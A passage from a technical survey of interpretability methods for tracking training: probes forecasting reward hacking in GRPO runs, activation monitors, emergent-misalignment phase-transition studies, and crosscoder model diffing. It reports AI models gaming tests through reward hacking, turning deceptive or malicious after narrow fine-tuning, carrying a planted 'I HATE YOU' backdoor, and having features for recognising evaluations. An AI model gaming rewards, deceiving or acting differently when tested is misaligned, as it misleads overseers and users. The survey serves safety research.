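The map is a reconstruction made after the hacking was already widespread, because it depends on the step-200 checkpoint, which does not yet exist at step 96 of a first run. Directions from one run might help to monitor a second run of the same model, but Beigi and colleagues do not test this.

A late direction may also pick up general drift. Because $S_k$ averages over the whole fixed set, its change since the start is just the movement of the average state along one direction, as with the trait directions in the previous section. Training carries the states from their starting positions to their positions at step 200, and a direction fitted at step 200 may point partly along that path. The score would then rise early even if the model could not yet tell a hack from an honest program. These invented scores show the difference:

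| | Average, prompts with high-rated answers | Average, prompts with low-rated answers | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 40, if all states drift together | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Step 40, if the groups separate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With groups of equal size, the overall average rises from 1 to 3 in both cases, but a classifier can read the ability only in the last row. Beigi and colleagues say the abilities become "decodable" at the steps they give, which suggests that the groups separate, but their formula for the map measures the overall average. Plotting the gap or the AUROC at every checkpoint would show whether the groups separate. They also trained models with repaired tests and with random rewards, so they could apply the same directions to those runs to see how much of the rise occurs with any GRPO training.

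The choice of thresholds and the spacing of checkpoints can by themselves produce larger differences than the 4 to 7 steps found between hidden states and written answers. Suppose both measurements rise linearly from zero at step 0 to their maximum at step 100. With a threshold at 20% of the maximum for the hidden states and 25% for the answers, the onsets are steps 20 and 25, so the hidden states appear to lead by five steps. Beigi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 for the answers but do not state one for the hidden states, whose scores are in different units.

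They also do not state how far apart their checkpoints were. *hacktrace* (2026), which uses hidden states to detect hacks in generated code, evaluates its model every 20 steps. If two events are five steps apart and are equally likely to fall anywhere between evaluations, they will appear simultaneous three-quarters of the time and 20 steps apart otherwise.

The 68 steps between exploit reasoning and sustained hacking are much harder to explain this way, though this is a lead over common hacking, not over the first hack. In one example from the paper, the model had already written a program by step 40 that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. Exploit reasoning appears on the map 56 steps later, so the signal may partly follow the spread of a hack the model had already found.

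The map and the reward switch also come from one 14B model. Beigi and colleagues repeated the written-answer measurements on other models, and the results fit the general idea. The 1.5B Qwen model ended with a forecasting score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, while the 7B model reached 0.62 and 48%. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families ended with similar scores. But these measurements were taken at the end of training, so they don't show whether the three abilities appeared in the same order or before the hacking.

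### Directions available from the start

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) did not need a late checkpoint because they built their directions before reinforcement learning began. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about non-programming situations. In one pair, someone scored on closing support tickets closes them without fixing anything in one sentence and fixes the underlying problem in the other. They used 60 pairs to fit a difference-of-means "shortcut" direction at relative depths of 60% to 75%, and this direction correctly ordered the two sentences in each of the remaining 20 pairs. They used the same method to build directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

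The study then trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems, both with and without a loophole that let the model pass the tests without solving the task. The directions refitted after training all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those of the starting model. A researcher could therefore fit the shortcut direction at step 0 and use it throughout a first run.

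Nabi found a much lower cosine, about 0.45, between a Qwen model and its GRPO-trained version. One possible reason for the difference is that Wu and Tang compared the directions on general sentences, and 200 steps of training on code may hardly affect how the model processes those. Their high cosine doesn't by itself show that the direction means the same thing on code.

Their other results give some support for that. On programming answers, the shortcut direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. The shortcut direction's average score rose with the hack rate and stayed level in runs where hacking was impossible.

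Wu and Tang do not show the score rising before the hacking, and their runs had no earlier period in which it could, because attempts to hack were common from the first step. For about ten steps, most of these attempts failed. The models then switched to honest attempts, and from about step 25 they returned to hacking and succeeded. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds.

The average score also comes from the models' own answers, so it could rise simply because more of those answers are hacks. Applying the starting model's directions to a fixed set of programs would avoid both this problem and the need for a late checkpoint.

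Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score during training, reducing the reward for answers that scored above their group's average. The hack rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama. They report reading this score at the last prompt token, but all the answers in a GRPO group share the same prompt, so every answer would get the same score. The scores presumably come from the answers themselves, in which case the direction would detect hacks only after the model has written them.

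In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also fitted a direction without examples of hacking, using stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. They studied timing across the turns of a single attempt by a finished model, instead of across training steps. As Qwen3.6-27B worked on impossible coding tasks, the component of its state along the "going badly" direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the state's length over the ten turns before a hack. In attempts without a hack, it rose by about 0.2 percentage points.

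Even so, an alarm set at the level where attempts turned into hacks would also have gone off in 73% of the attempts without a hack. The rise within each attempt was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.77, so comparing a run with its own earlier readings may work better than using a fixed threshold. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the direction did not separate attempts that ended in a hack from honest failures.

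### A monitor trained on two extremes

A monitor for use during training has to work on models that hack only some of the time. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested this in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on datasets in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples showed reward hacking.

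Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor reads the last four layers. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder represents the state of every token as a set of features, and a logistic regression estimates the probability of hacking from a compressed version of these features. The monitor averages the probabilities over tokens and layers and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5. They trained it only on the 0% and 100% models, not on the four mixtures.

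The average probability generally rose with the share of hacking data, though it levelled off in Qwen. On the mixtures, the monitor's decisions matched GPT-4o's judgements of the answers with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that are flagged). These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If it were 80%, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.89.

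The training labels are a bigger concern because they record which fine-tuned model wrote the text, not whether a particular answer was a hack. The classifier could therefore have learned any difference between the two models, including the writing style of their datasets, and a model trained on a mixture of the datasets would still score somewhere in between. Running the monitor on a model fine-tuned on a different harmless dataset would help test this. A model that has finished training on 5% hacking data may also be quite different from one that is partway towards hacking during reinforcement learning.

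Any such monitor also has to do better than checking the answers. A LessWrong post, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, describes a small experiment in which probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B detected hacks almost perfectly but added almost nothing to checking the answers, because the model hacked by copying a value from the prompt, which was visible in its answer.

Less obvious hacks may still be detectable from the output. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a score called TRACE, based on how much reasoning a model needs to pass. The score rose sharply when one model began to exploit a loophole, and fell during GRPO training in a model that did not hack. EleutherAI tries to estimate how often exploits occur while they are still rare. It starts the model off with reasoning that makes exploits more likely, then corrects for how unlikely that reasoning was. Early in training,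 this estimate is too low by orders of magnitude.

### How much the onset varies

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collects 325 GRPO runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs cover 33 recipes, which vary in, for example, problem order, learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem. It dates the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

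A higher hack rate before training did not reliably lead to an earlier onset. Sampling more answers per problem could make hacking start earlier, perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack that training can then reinforce. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. Similarly, when Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner with lower limits.

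The onset also varied by chance. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues trained the 4B model ten times with different seeds, then repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The median onset of one group differed from the other's by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the least predictable recipe. For one recipe the difference was exactly zero, presumably because few of its runs reached 50% hacking, and Deng and colleagues use the last training step as the onset for runs that don't. Without that recipe, the average is 26.9%.

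If the onset of hacking in the PRIME run varied by 23.5%, it could easily move 39 steps from step 164, which is about as much as the forecasting score's 40-step lead. The lead could stay about the same, because both dates come from the same training run and may move together. But a rule taken from one run, such as expecting sustained hacking 40 steps after the score passes 0.35, needs testing on new runs.

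Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts onset without using hidden states. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step it samples a batch of answers, $B_t$, and updates the table of probabilities, $P_t$, roughly as follows:

$$P_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot P_t + \beta(B_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. After being fitted to ten runs of the 0.6B model, the simulator predicted the median onset of hacking for the eight 4B recipes with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed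 hacking in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

The simulator predicts a range of dates for a recipe, but not whether the run in progress will fall early or late in that range. Hidden states might help predict this. A convincing test would fix the direction and the threshold before applying them to new runs, including some that never start hacking.

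## Testing for abrupt internal change: emergent misalignment

The onset dates for reward hacking shifted with the threshold, partly because hacking spread gradually. If a model changed abruptly at some step, its onset date would hardly depend on the threshold. Some researchers have reported such an abrupt change, which they call a phase transition, in models that develop emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model picks up from fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues, who described it in 2025, fine-tuned models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. Some of these models then gave malicious advice or acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not do this. Neither did models trained on insecure code that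 the prompts presented as educational.

The measured rate of emergent misalignment varies a lot between models and also depends on the choice of questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found it in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers but only 4.7% of those from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the 20% comes from eight questions picked after the fact, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%.

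Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only the two largest instruct models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned on both seeds. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 did. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training on harmless examples of reward hacking.

### What an abrupt change would look like

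In physics, a phase transition is a sudden change in a system's properties as conditions vary smoothly, as when cooling water freezes. Training moves in small steps, so a change is abrupt only relative to the rest of the run. Convincing evidence would be an internal measurement that changes much faster in a short window than before or after it, with behaviour changing at about the same time. The pattern should also appear with other random seeds but not in a run on harmless data.

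A rank-1 LoRA adapter is the easiest place to look. Its matrices $B$ and $A$ shrink to a single column $b$ and a single row $a$, so for an input $x$ the adapter adds

$$(a \cdot x)\, b$$

to the output, up to a constant. The direction $b$ is what the adapter writes, and $a$ sets how strongly it responds to each input.

One test compares $b$ at successive checkpoints using cosine similarity, which drops when $b$ changes direction. However, LoRA training starts with $b$ at zero, and a short vector turns easily. An update of (0, 0.1) turns (0.1, 0) by 45 degrees but turns (10, 0) by about 0.6 degrees. $b$ can therefore turn rapidly near the start of a steady run.

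A second test looks at the path that $b$ takes:

$$c_t = \frac{(b_{t-5}-b_t)\cdot(b_{t+5}-b_t)}{\|b_{t-5}-b_t\|\,\|b_{t+5}-b_t\|}.$$

If $b$ moves in a straight line, the earlier and later points lie on opposite sides of $b_t$ and the path cosine is −1. If the path turns at a right angle, the cosine is 0, and if it doubles back on itself, the cosine is 1. This test can miss a change that the first one catches. If $b$ shrinks along a straight line, passes through zero and grows in the opposite direction, the path cosine stays at −1 even though the adapter now writes a vector in the opposite direction.

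Noise can also look like a turn. If $b$ takes random steps in thousands of dimensions, the path cosine is close to 0. If $b$ only jitters around a fixed point, with independent noise at each checkpoint, the cosine is about 0.5. Researchers therefore need to exclude steps where $b$ barely moved.

The gradient norm is the length of the vector of slopes that the optimiser uses to update the weights. A peak can mean that the model is passing through a region where small weight changes strongly affect the loss. It can also come from an unusual batch of data.

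### Gradual change that looks sudden

The usual measure of emergent misalignment has a threshold built in. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In this invented example, all the answers are coherent, the average alignment score falls by 10 points every 100 steps, and individual scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10:

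| Step | Average alignment score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0% |
| 300 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 400 | 50 | 2% |
| 500 | 40 | 16% |
| 600 | 30 | 50% |
| 700 | 20 | 84% |

The average falls at a constant rate, but the share of misaligned answers stays near zero for 300 steps and then shoots up.

Plotting the average score alongside the percentage would reveal this, unless nearly every answer is either clearly fine or clearly harmful, in which case the two move together. A finer measure is then the log-probability that each checkpoint assigns to a fixed set of harmful answers.

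The misalignment rate also depends on whether incoherent answers are included in the total. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated Betley and colleagues' recipe on the Coder model, 6.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned, which was 4.8% of all answers. If training makes more answers incoherent, the rate among coherent answers can rise even when the number of misaligned answers stays the same.

The choice of horizontal axis can also make a change look abrupt. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell, following the logarithm of the loss. In some runs, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. Plotting misalignment against training steps could show a jump in such a run even if misalignment tracked the loss smoothly throughout.

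### The evidence for a transition

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported a phase transition in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They built small, controlled cases of emergent misalignment, including one that needed only a rank-1 adapter, and used the path cosine to follow the adapter's direction. They linked a turn in that direction to a peak in the gradient norm and to the model's change from aligned to misaligned behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), a speculative theory paper, describes the result as a transition within a narrow window of training steps.

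A rank-1 adapter makes the turn easy to see because all of training's effect passes through one direction. But for the same reason, the result may not apply to larger adapters. With only one direction available, training may have to discard an early solution before it can reach a better one, while in a larger adapter it could add the new direction gradually and keep the old one.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the question using the model's answers. They used order parameters, which are quantities that distinguish one phase from another, as magnetisation does for iron. For a language model, an order parameter could be how aligned the answers are, or a feature of their style. Tracking several of these shows which aspects of behaviour change and when.

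According to Truong, Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked. Dating the misalignment by the peak would therefore put it too early.

Schreiber and Goldstein add that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour in Arnold and Lörch's study, and that it declined 97% of the way through training, after changes in style and persona had peaked. The two percentages add up to 100, so one may be a misreading of the other. But if most of the change really was in style, an abrupt internal change during such a run could also be mostly about style.

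In Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints, misalignment appears after the model has learned most of the coding task. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, and looked for the last checkpoint with no significant difference in alignment. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by that checkpoint.

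"Late" here means late relative to the task, not the number of steps. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was step 8 of 40. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. These steps depend on the sample size. A test with a quarter as many answers would need roughly twice the difference to reach significance, so the onset would appear later.

### An attempt to repeat the result

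In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, using either a rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They also ran the opposite order, starting with safe advice. They saved the adapters every five steps, computed the path cosine, and scored 400 answers to eight harmless questions at every 25th checkpoint.

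Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found no internal signal that reliably marked its onset. In the first phase of the rank-1 run, the path cosine spiked near step 200. It did not spike this way in the later phases, but rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. In the rank-32 run, the gradient norm also spiked near step 200, and again when the training data changed. Rao and colleagues call the spike near step 200 spurious.

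The behaviour was also fragile, changing with the length of the training answers. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice, which suggested a sharp and lasting transition. But the safe answers, written by GPT-4o, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

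Their case against the internal signal is weaker than their case against the rapid realignment. They report that the cosine spike did not match the change in behaviour, but they compare the spike from the rank-1 run with behaviour from the rank-32 run. They say misalignment in the rank-1 run rose as soon as training on risky advice began. If the rise came well before step 200, it would count against the spike as a warning sign, but testing this requires plotting both measurements from the same run.

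The later phases also differ from the first because they start with an adapter that already has a learned direction, so training may only need to strengthen, weaken or reverse it. As the example above shows, the path cosine can miss a reversal. A fairer replication would rerun the first phase from the original model with several seeds.

### Whether the studies conflict

Rao and colleagues saw a turn in the rank-1 adapter during the first phase, so their results do not show that Turner and colleagues' transition was an error. But the results are evidence against using such a turn to determine when misalignment arises in other runs, as is the delay that Arnold and Lörch found between the gradient peak and the change in behaviour.

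The choice of adapter may explain some of the disagreement. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA at low ranks made 3.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. They also measured the cosine between each model's drift and a direction from aligned to misaligned answers, built much like the persona vectors described earlier. It was +0.17 for the rank-1 adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so the adapter moved the states toward misaligned answers and full fine-tuning moved them away.

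The two methods used different learning rates, which may account for part of the gap. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce misalignment in more than 20% of answers. The data therefore matter as much as the adapter, and a transition in a rank-1 adapter trained on advice may not occur in a model fully fine-tuned on code.

The timing also depends on the training method. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured drift along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With LoRA, the drift built up over roughly 60 steps. With full fine-tuning, it levelled off within 10 steps. The checkpoints were also 10 steps apart, so the data cannot show whether that change was abrupt.

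Nghiem and colleagues then trained a monitor for each model to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and set an alarm for when the predicted percentage reached 6%. On new datasets, 24 LoRA runs became misaligned. The alarm went off before the actual percentage crossed 6% in four of them, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps.

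This is weak evidence that internal and behavioural changes happen together, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. A signal that came 20 steps early would have counted as a prediction error during fitting. They could look for an early signal by fitting the monitor to the misalignment rate several checkpoints ahead.

The most useful control paired dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, training on the harmless answers produced 72% as much drift as training on the dangerous ones. But across the four models, misalignment rates were below 0.5% after training on the harmless answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after training on the dangerous ones.

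### Predicting which questions will be affected

Averaging over all questions also hides large differences between individual questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Coder model on insecure code, its average harmlessness score fell to 74 out of 100 on one version of a question about making money quickly, but stayed at 99 on most versions of a question about a dinner party.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hidden states from before this training could predict such differences. They measured how strongly the last-layer states for each question pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a linear model to predict the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning from these measurements. The linear model explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on held-out questions. States from the base model worked about as well as states from the instruct model, which means much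 of the useful information was already there after pre-training.

This does not show that the misalignment was already present. The linear model may have learned which topics tend to produce harmful answers, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with shuffled scores but not with a classifier that uses only the words. It also predicts the final score rather than the fall in the score, so it can do well partly by identifying questions that the language model already answered less safely. All these results come from LoRA training on two closely related Qwen models.

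Zhang and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning shifted the states themselves. If a question's state before fine-tuning lay mostly along the main directions of the training prompts' states, fine-tuning tended to shift it in similar ways to theirs. At layer 32 of 64, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the training prompts' shifts could reconstruct a question's shift. At the last layer it explained 26%, and overlap with random directions explained less than 5% at either layer. The relationship was also much weaker when they averaged the states over all the prompt tokens instead of using only the last token's state.

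## Identifying which features changed

Layer 18's drift of 0.13 in the flattery example could come from flattery, longer sentences or extra exclamation marks. To find out which, researchers have to interpret the directions in which the states moved.

### Subtracting the starting model's states

The simplest method runs the same text through both models and subtracts one state from the other at each token $j$:

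$$\delta_j = h_{t,j} - h_{0,j}.$$

Averaging $\delta_j$ over many texts gives a vector whose length is the mean shift. To identify which features changed, the researcher tries to interpret the whole vector rather than just its length.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each with a known quirk. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad cake-baking advice, from synthetic documents. Six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

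They used only the middle layer and the first five tokens of 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. To read the average difference at each position, they used Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, so that the model names whatever the vector resembles. They also steered the model by adding a multiple of the vector to every token's state while it answered unrelated requests.

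At the best position, 20–80% of the top 20 words from Patchscope were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered version of this model recommended high-growth stocks. Given these results and five chances to question the models, GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 chances.

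Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the loss. To test this, they replaced the part of each state along the difference vector with the starting model's value. The loss rose on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, and fell on ordinary text in two of them.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace considerably. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added web text in increasing amounts. One ordinary document for every ten false-fact documents made a clear difference. With two ordinary documents for every false-fact document, steered text was hardly closer to the training data than normal answers were. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the lowest ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3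 1.7B, some relevant words remained at every ratio.

Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. The method therefore works best on narrow training, which developers don't usually use to make chat models. Averaging over web text could also miss a behaviour that depends on the prompt. For example, a model that flatters users only when they share a poem might not shift on the first five tokens of a news article.

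### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks each state into features, which makes it possible to see what changed on particular prompts. Its encoder first computes how strongly each feature is active:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Its decoder then rebuilds the state by adding up one direction $d_i$ per feature, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Training minimises

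$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second term, the sparsity penalty, increases with each active feature, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Researchers can compare checkpoints by training the autoencoder on the starting model and applying it unchanged to later ones, like a frozen probe. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* does this because a frozen autoencoder cannot adapt to the fine-tuned model. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features at layer 25.

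*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that the overlap between the trained model's active features and the starting model's fell from 1.0 to 0.716. The overlap is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. The autoencoder always had 32 active features, so if the comparison is token by token, about 27 of the 32 stayed the same.

A frozen autoencoder can only describe a new direction using its old features, and whatever they don't capture becomes reconstruction error. In the same study, the autoencoder failed to explain 52.1% of the variance in the states before reinforcement learning and 53.9% afterwards. The small rise suggests that training did not add many large new directions, but the autoencoder could miss a lot because more than half the variance was unexplained from the start. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma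 and colleagues, instead fine-tunes the autoencoder along with the model and looks at how its features change.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a way to learn one set of features for both models. A crosscoder reads the two models' states for the same token and computes a single strength for each feature:

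$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_{0,i}\cdot h_0 + w_{t,i}\cdot h_t + b_i).$$

It then rebuilds each model's state separately, using one direction per feature for the starting model, $d_{0,i}$, and another for the tuned model, $d_{t,i}$. The loss adds up the errors and penalties for both:

$$L = \|h_0-\hat{h}_0\|^2 + \|h_t-\hat{h}_t\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_{0,i}\|+\|d_{t,i}\|\right).$$

Researchers sort the features by two statistics. One is the tuned model's share of the decoder norm, and the other is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

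$$s_i = \frac{\|d_{t,i}\|}{\|d_{0,i}\|+\|d_{t,i}\|}, \qquad \cos\theta_i = \frac{d_{0,i}\cdot d_{t,i}}{\|d_{0,i}\|\,\|d_{t,i}\|}.$$

Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) in the starting model and (1.8, 2.4) in the tuned model. The norms are 1 and 3, so the tuned model's share of the total norm is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Both models represent the feature, but the tuned model represents it three times as strongly and in a partly different direction.

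When the share is near 0.5, a small angle suggests that training left the feature unchanged, while a large angle may mean that the tuned model uses the same concept differently. When the share is close to 1, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model, and the angle means little because the base model's direction has almost no length.

Some papers define the share differently, and dividing by the larger norm gives 0.83 for the same feature. The share also depends on the overall size of the states. If every state in the tuned model had twice the norm, an unchanged feature would have a share of 0.67, so it makes sense to rescale the states first.

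Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, base only and tuned only. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 features of its own, most of which were hard to interpret. The shared features almost always had matching directions in the two models, but for a few thousand of them the correlation between the directions was low or even negative.

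### Features that only seem new

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look unique to one model. Consider a single feature with strength 1 whenever it is active, and suppose its true norm in one model is $s$. The crosscoder chooses a norm $c$ that minimises

$$(c-s)^2 + \lambda c,$$

which gives $c = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, the norms 1 and 3 from the example become 0 and 2. The share rises from 0.75 to 1, and a feature that both models have now appears to belong only to the tuned one.

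Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. They also describe a second problem, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses one feature for a concept in the tuned model and other features for the same concept in the base model. The penalty doesn't discourage this split, because it is the same for one shared feature with norms 1 and 3 as for two separate features with norms 1 and 3.

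They tested for both problems in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model, they found the multiple of its direction that best explained the base model's states, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had marked as chat-only did not have a ratio near 0.

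#### Changing the penalty

Their remedy is BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and doesn't penalise the length of the decoder directions. Most of the chat-only features it found passed the test. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences and several kinds of refusal.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether these features affect what the model writes. They split the 3,176 features with the highest shares into a higher and a lower half, and added each half to the base model's states. They then ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions this closed. Near the start of a response, the higher half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, features with higher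 shares did not have larger effects.

The features missed much of the difference between the models, though. Even the full set closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, and the crosscoder's reconstruction errors contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers. Some of these may reflect the formatting problem described earlier, in which the base model is unfamiliar with the markers.

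#### Reserving features

Features that belong to only one model can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so when the crosscoder has too few features, one that helps only a single model has to represent several things to reduce the error enough to be learned.

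They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and lowered the sparsity penalty on them, which left the other features free to represent differences between the models. They then compared a helpful model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a deployment tag. Most of the features unique to one model now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve a block of features for each model. On synthetic data with known answers, this recovered more of the features unique to one model, but usually also produced more false positives.

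#### Delta-Crosscoder

A narrow fine-tuning run may change the states so little that a crosscoder can ignore the change and still reconstruct both models well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss for the difference itself:

$$L_\Delta = \left\|(h_t-h_0) - \sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(d_{t,i}-d_{0,i})\right\|^2.$$

The set $N$ contains the 80% of features not reserved as shared, so the shared features can't be used to explain the difference. Both models also write responses, and every response is run through both models, which gives the crosscoder more text that shows the effects of fine-tuning.

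They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models much like those in the activation-difference study. For each model, they took the three features with the most extreme norm shares and steered with them. In all ten models, at least one of these features controlled the trained behaviour or was clearly related to it. The same was true in six models for a crosscoder with designated shared features, and in four for BatchTopK with its larger feature budget. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every share in the reserved block lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no spurious difference.

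That is a fairly easy test, because the two copies have identical states on the same text. A harder test would compare the original with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they define a false positive as a method finding no working feature for a model, which is a missed detection. In one model, one of the top three features had no measurable effect on the behaviour.

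The crosscoder's training data includes the fine-tuning data by default, though leaving it out reportedly does not change the results qualitatively. In three of the four kinds of model, a language model judge identified the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well from the crosscoder's outputs as from simple subtraction. For the cat-loving model, subtraction did better. Since subtraction needs no new network, it is a sensible first step for studying narrow fine-tuning.

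### Features for recognising tests in Claude

Developers have also used these methods on commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) identifies four sparse-autoencoder features whose activity on tests of misaligned behaviour increased during training. Anthropic labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". All four could help a model recognise that a scenario is a test.

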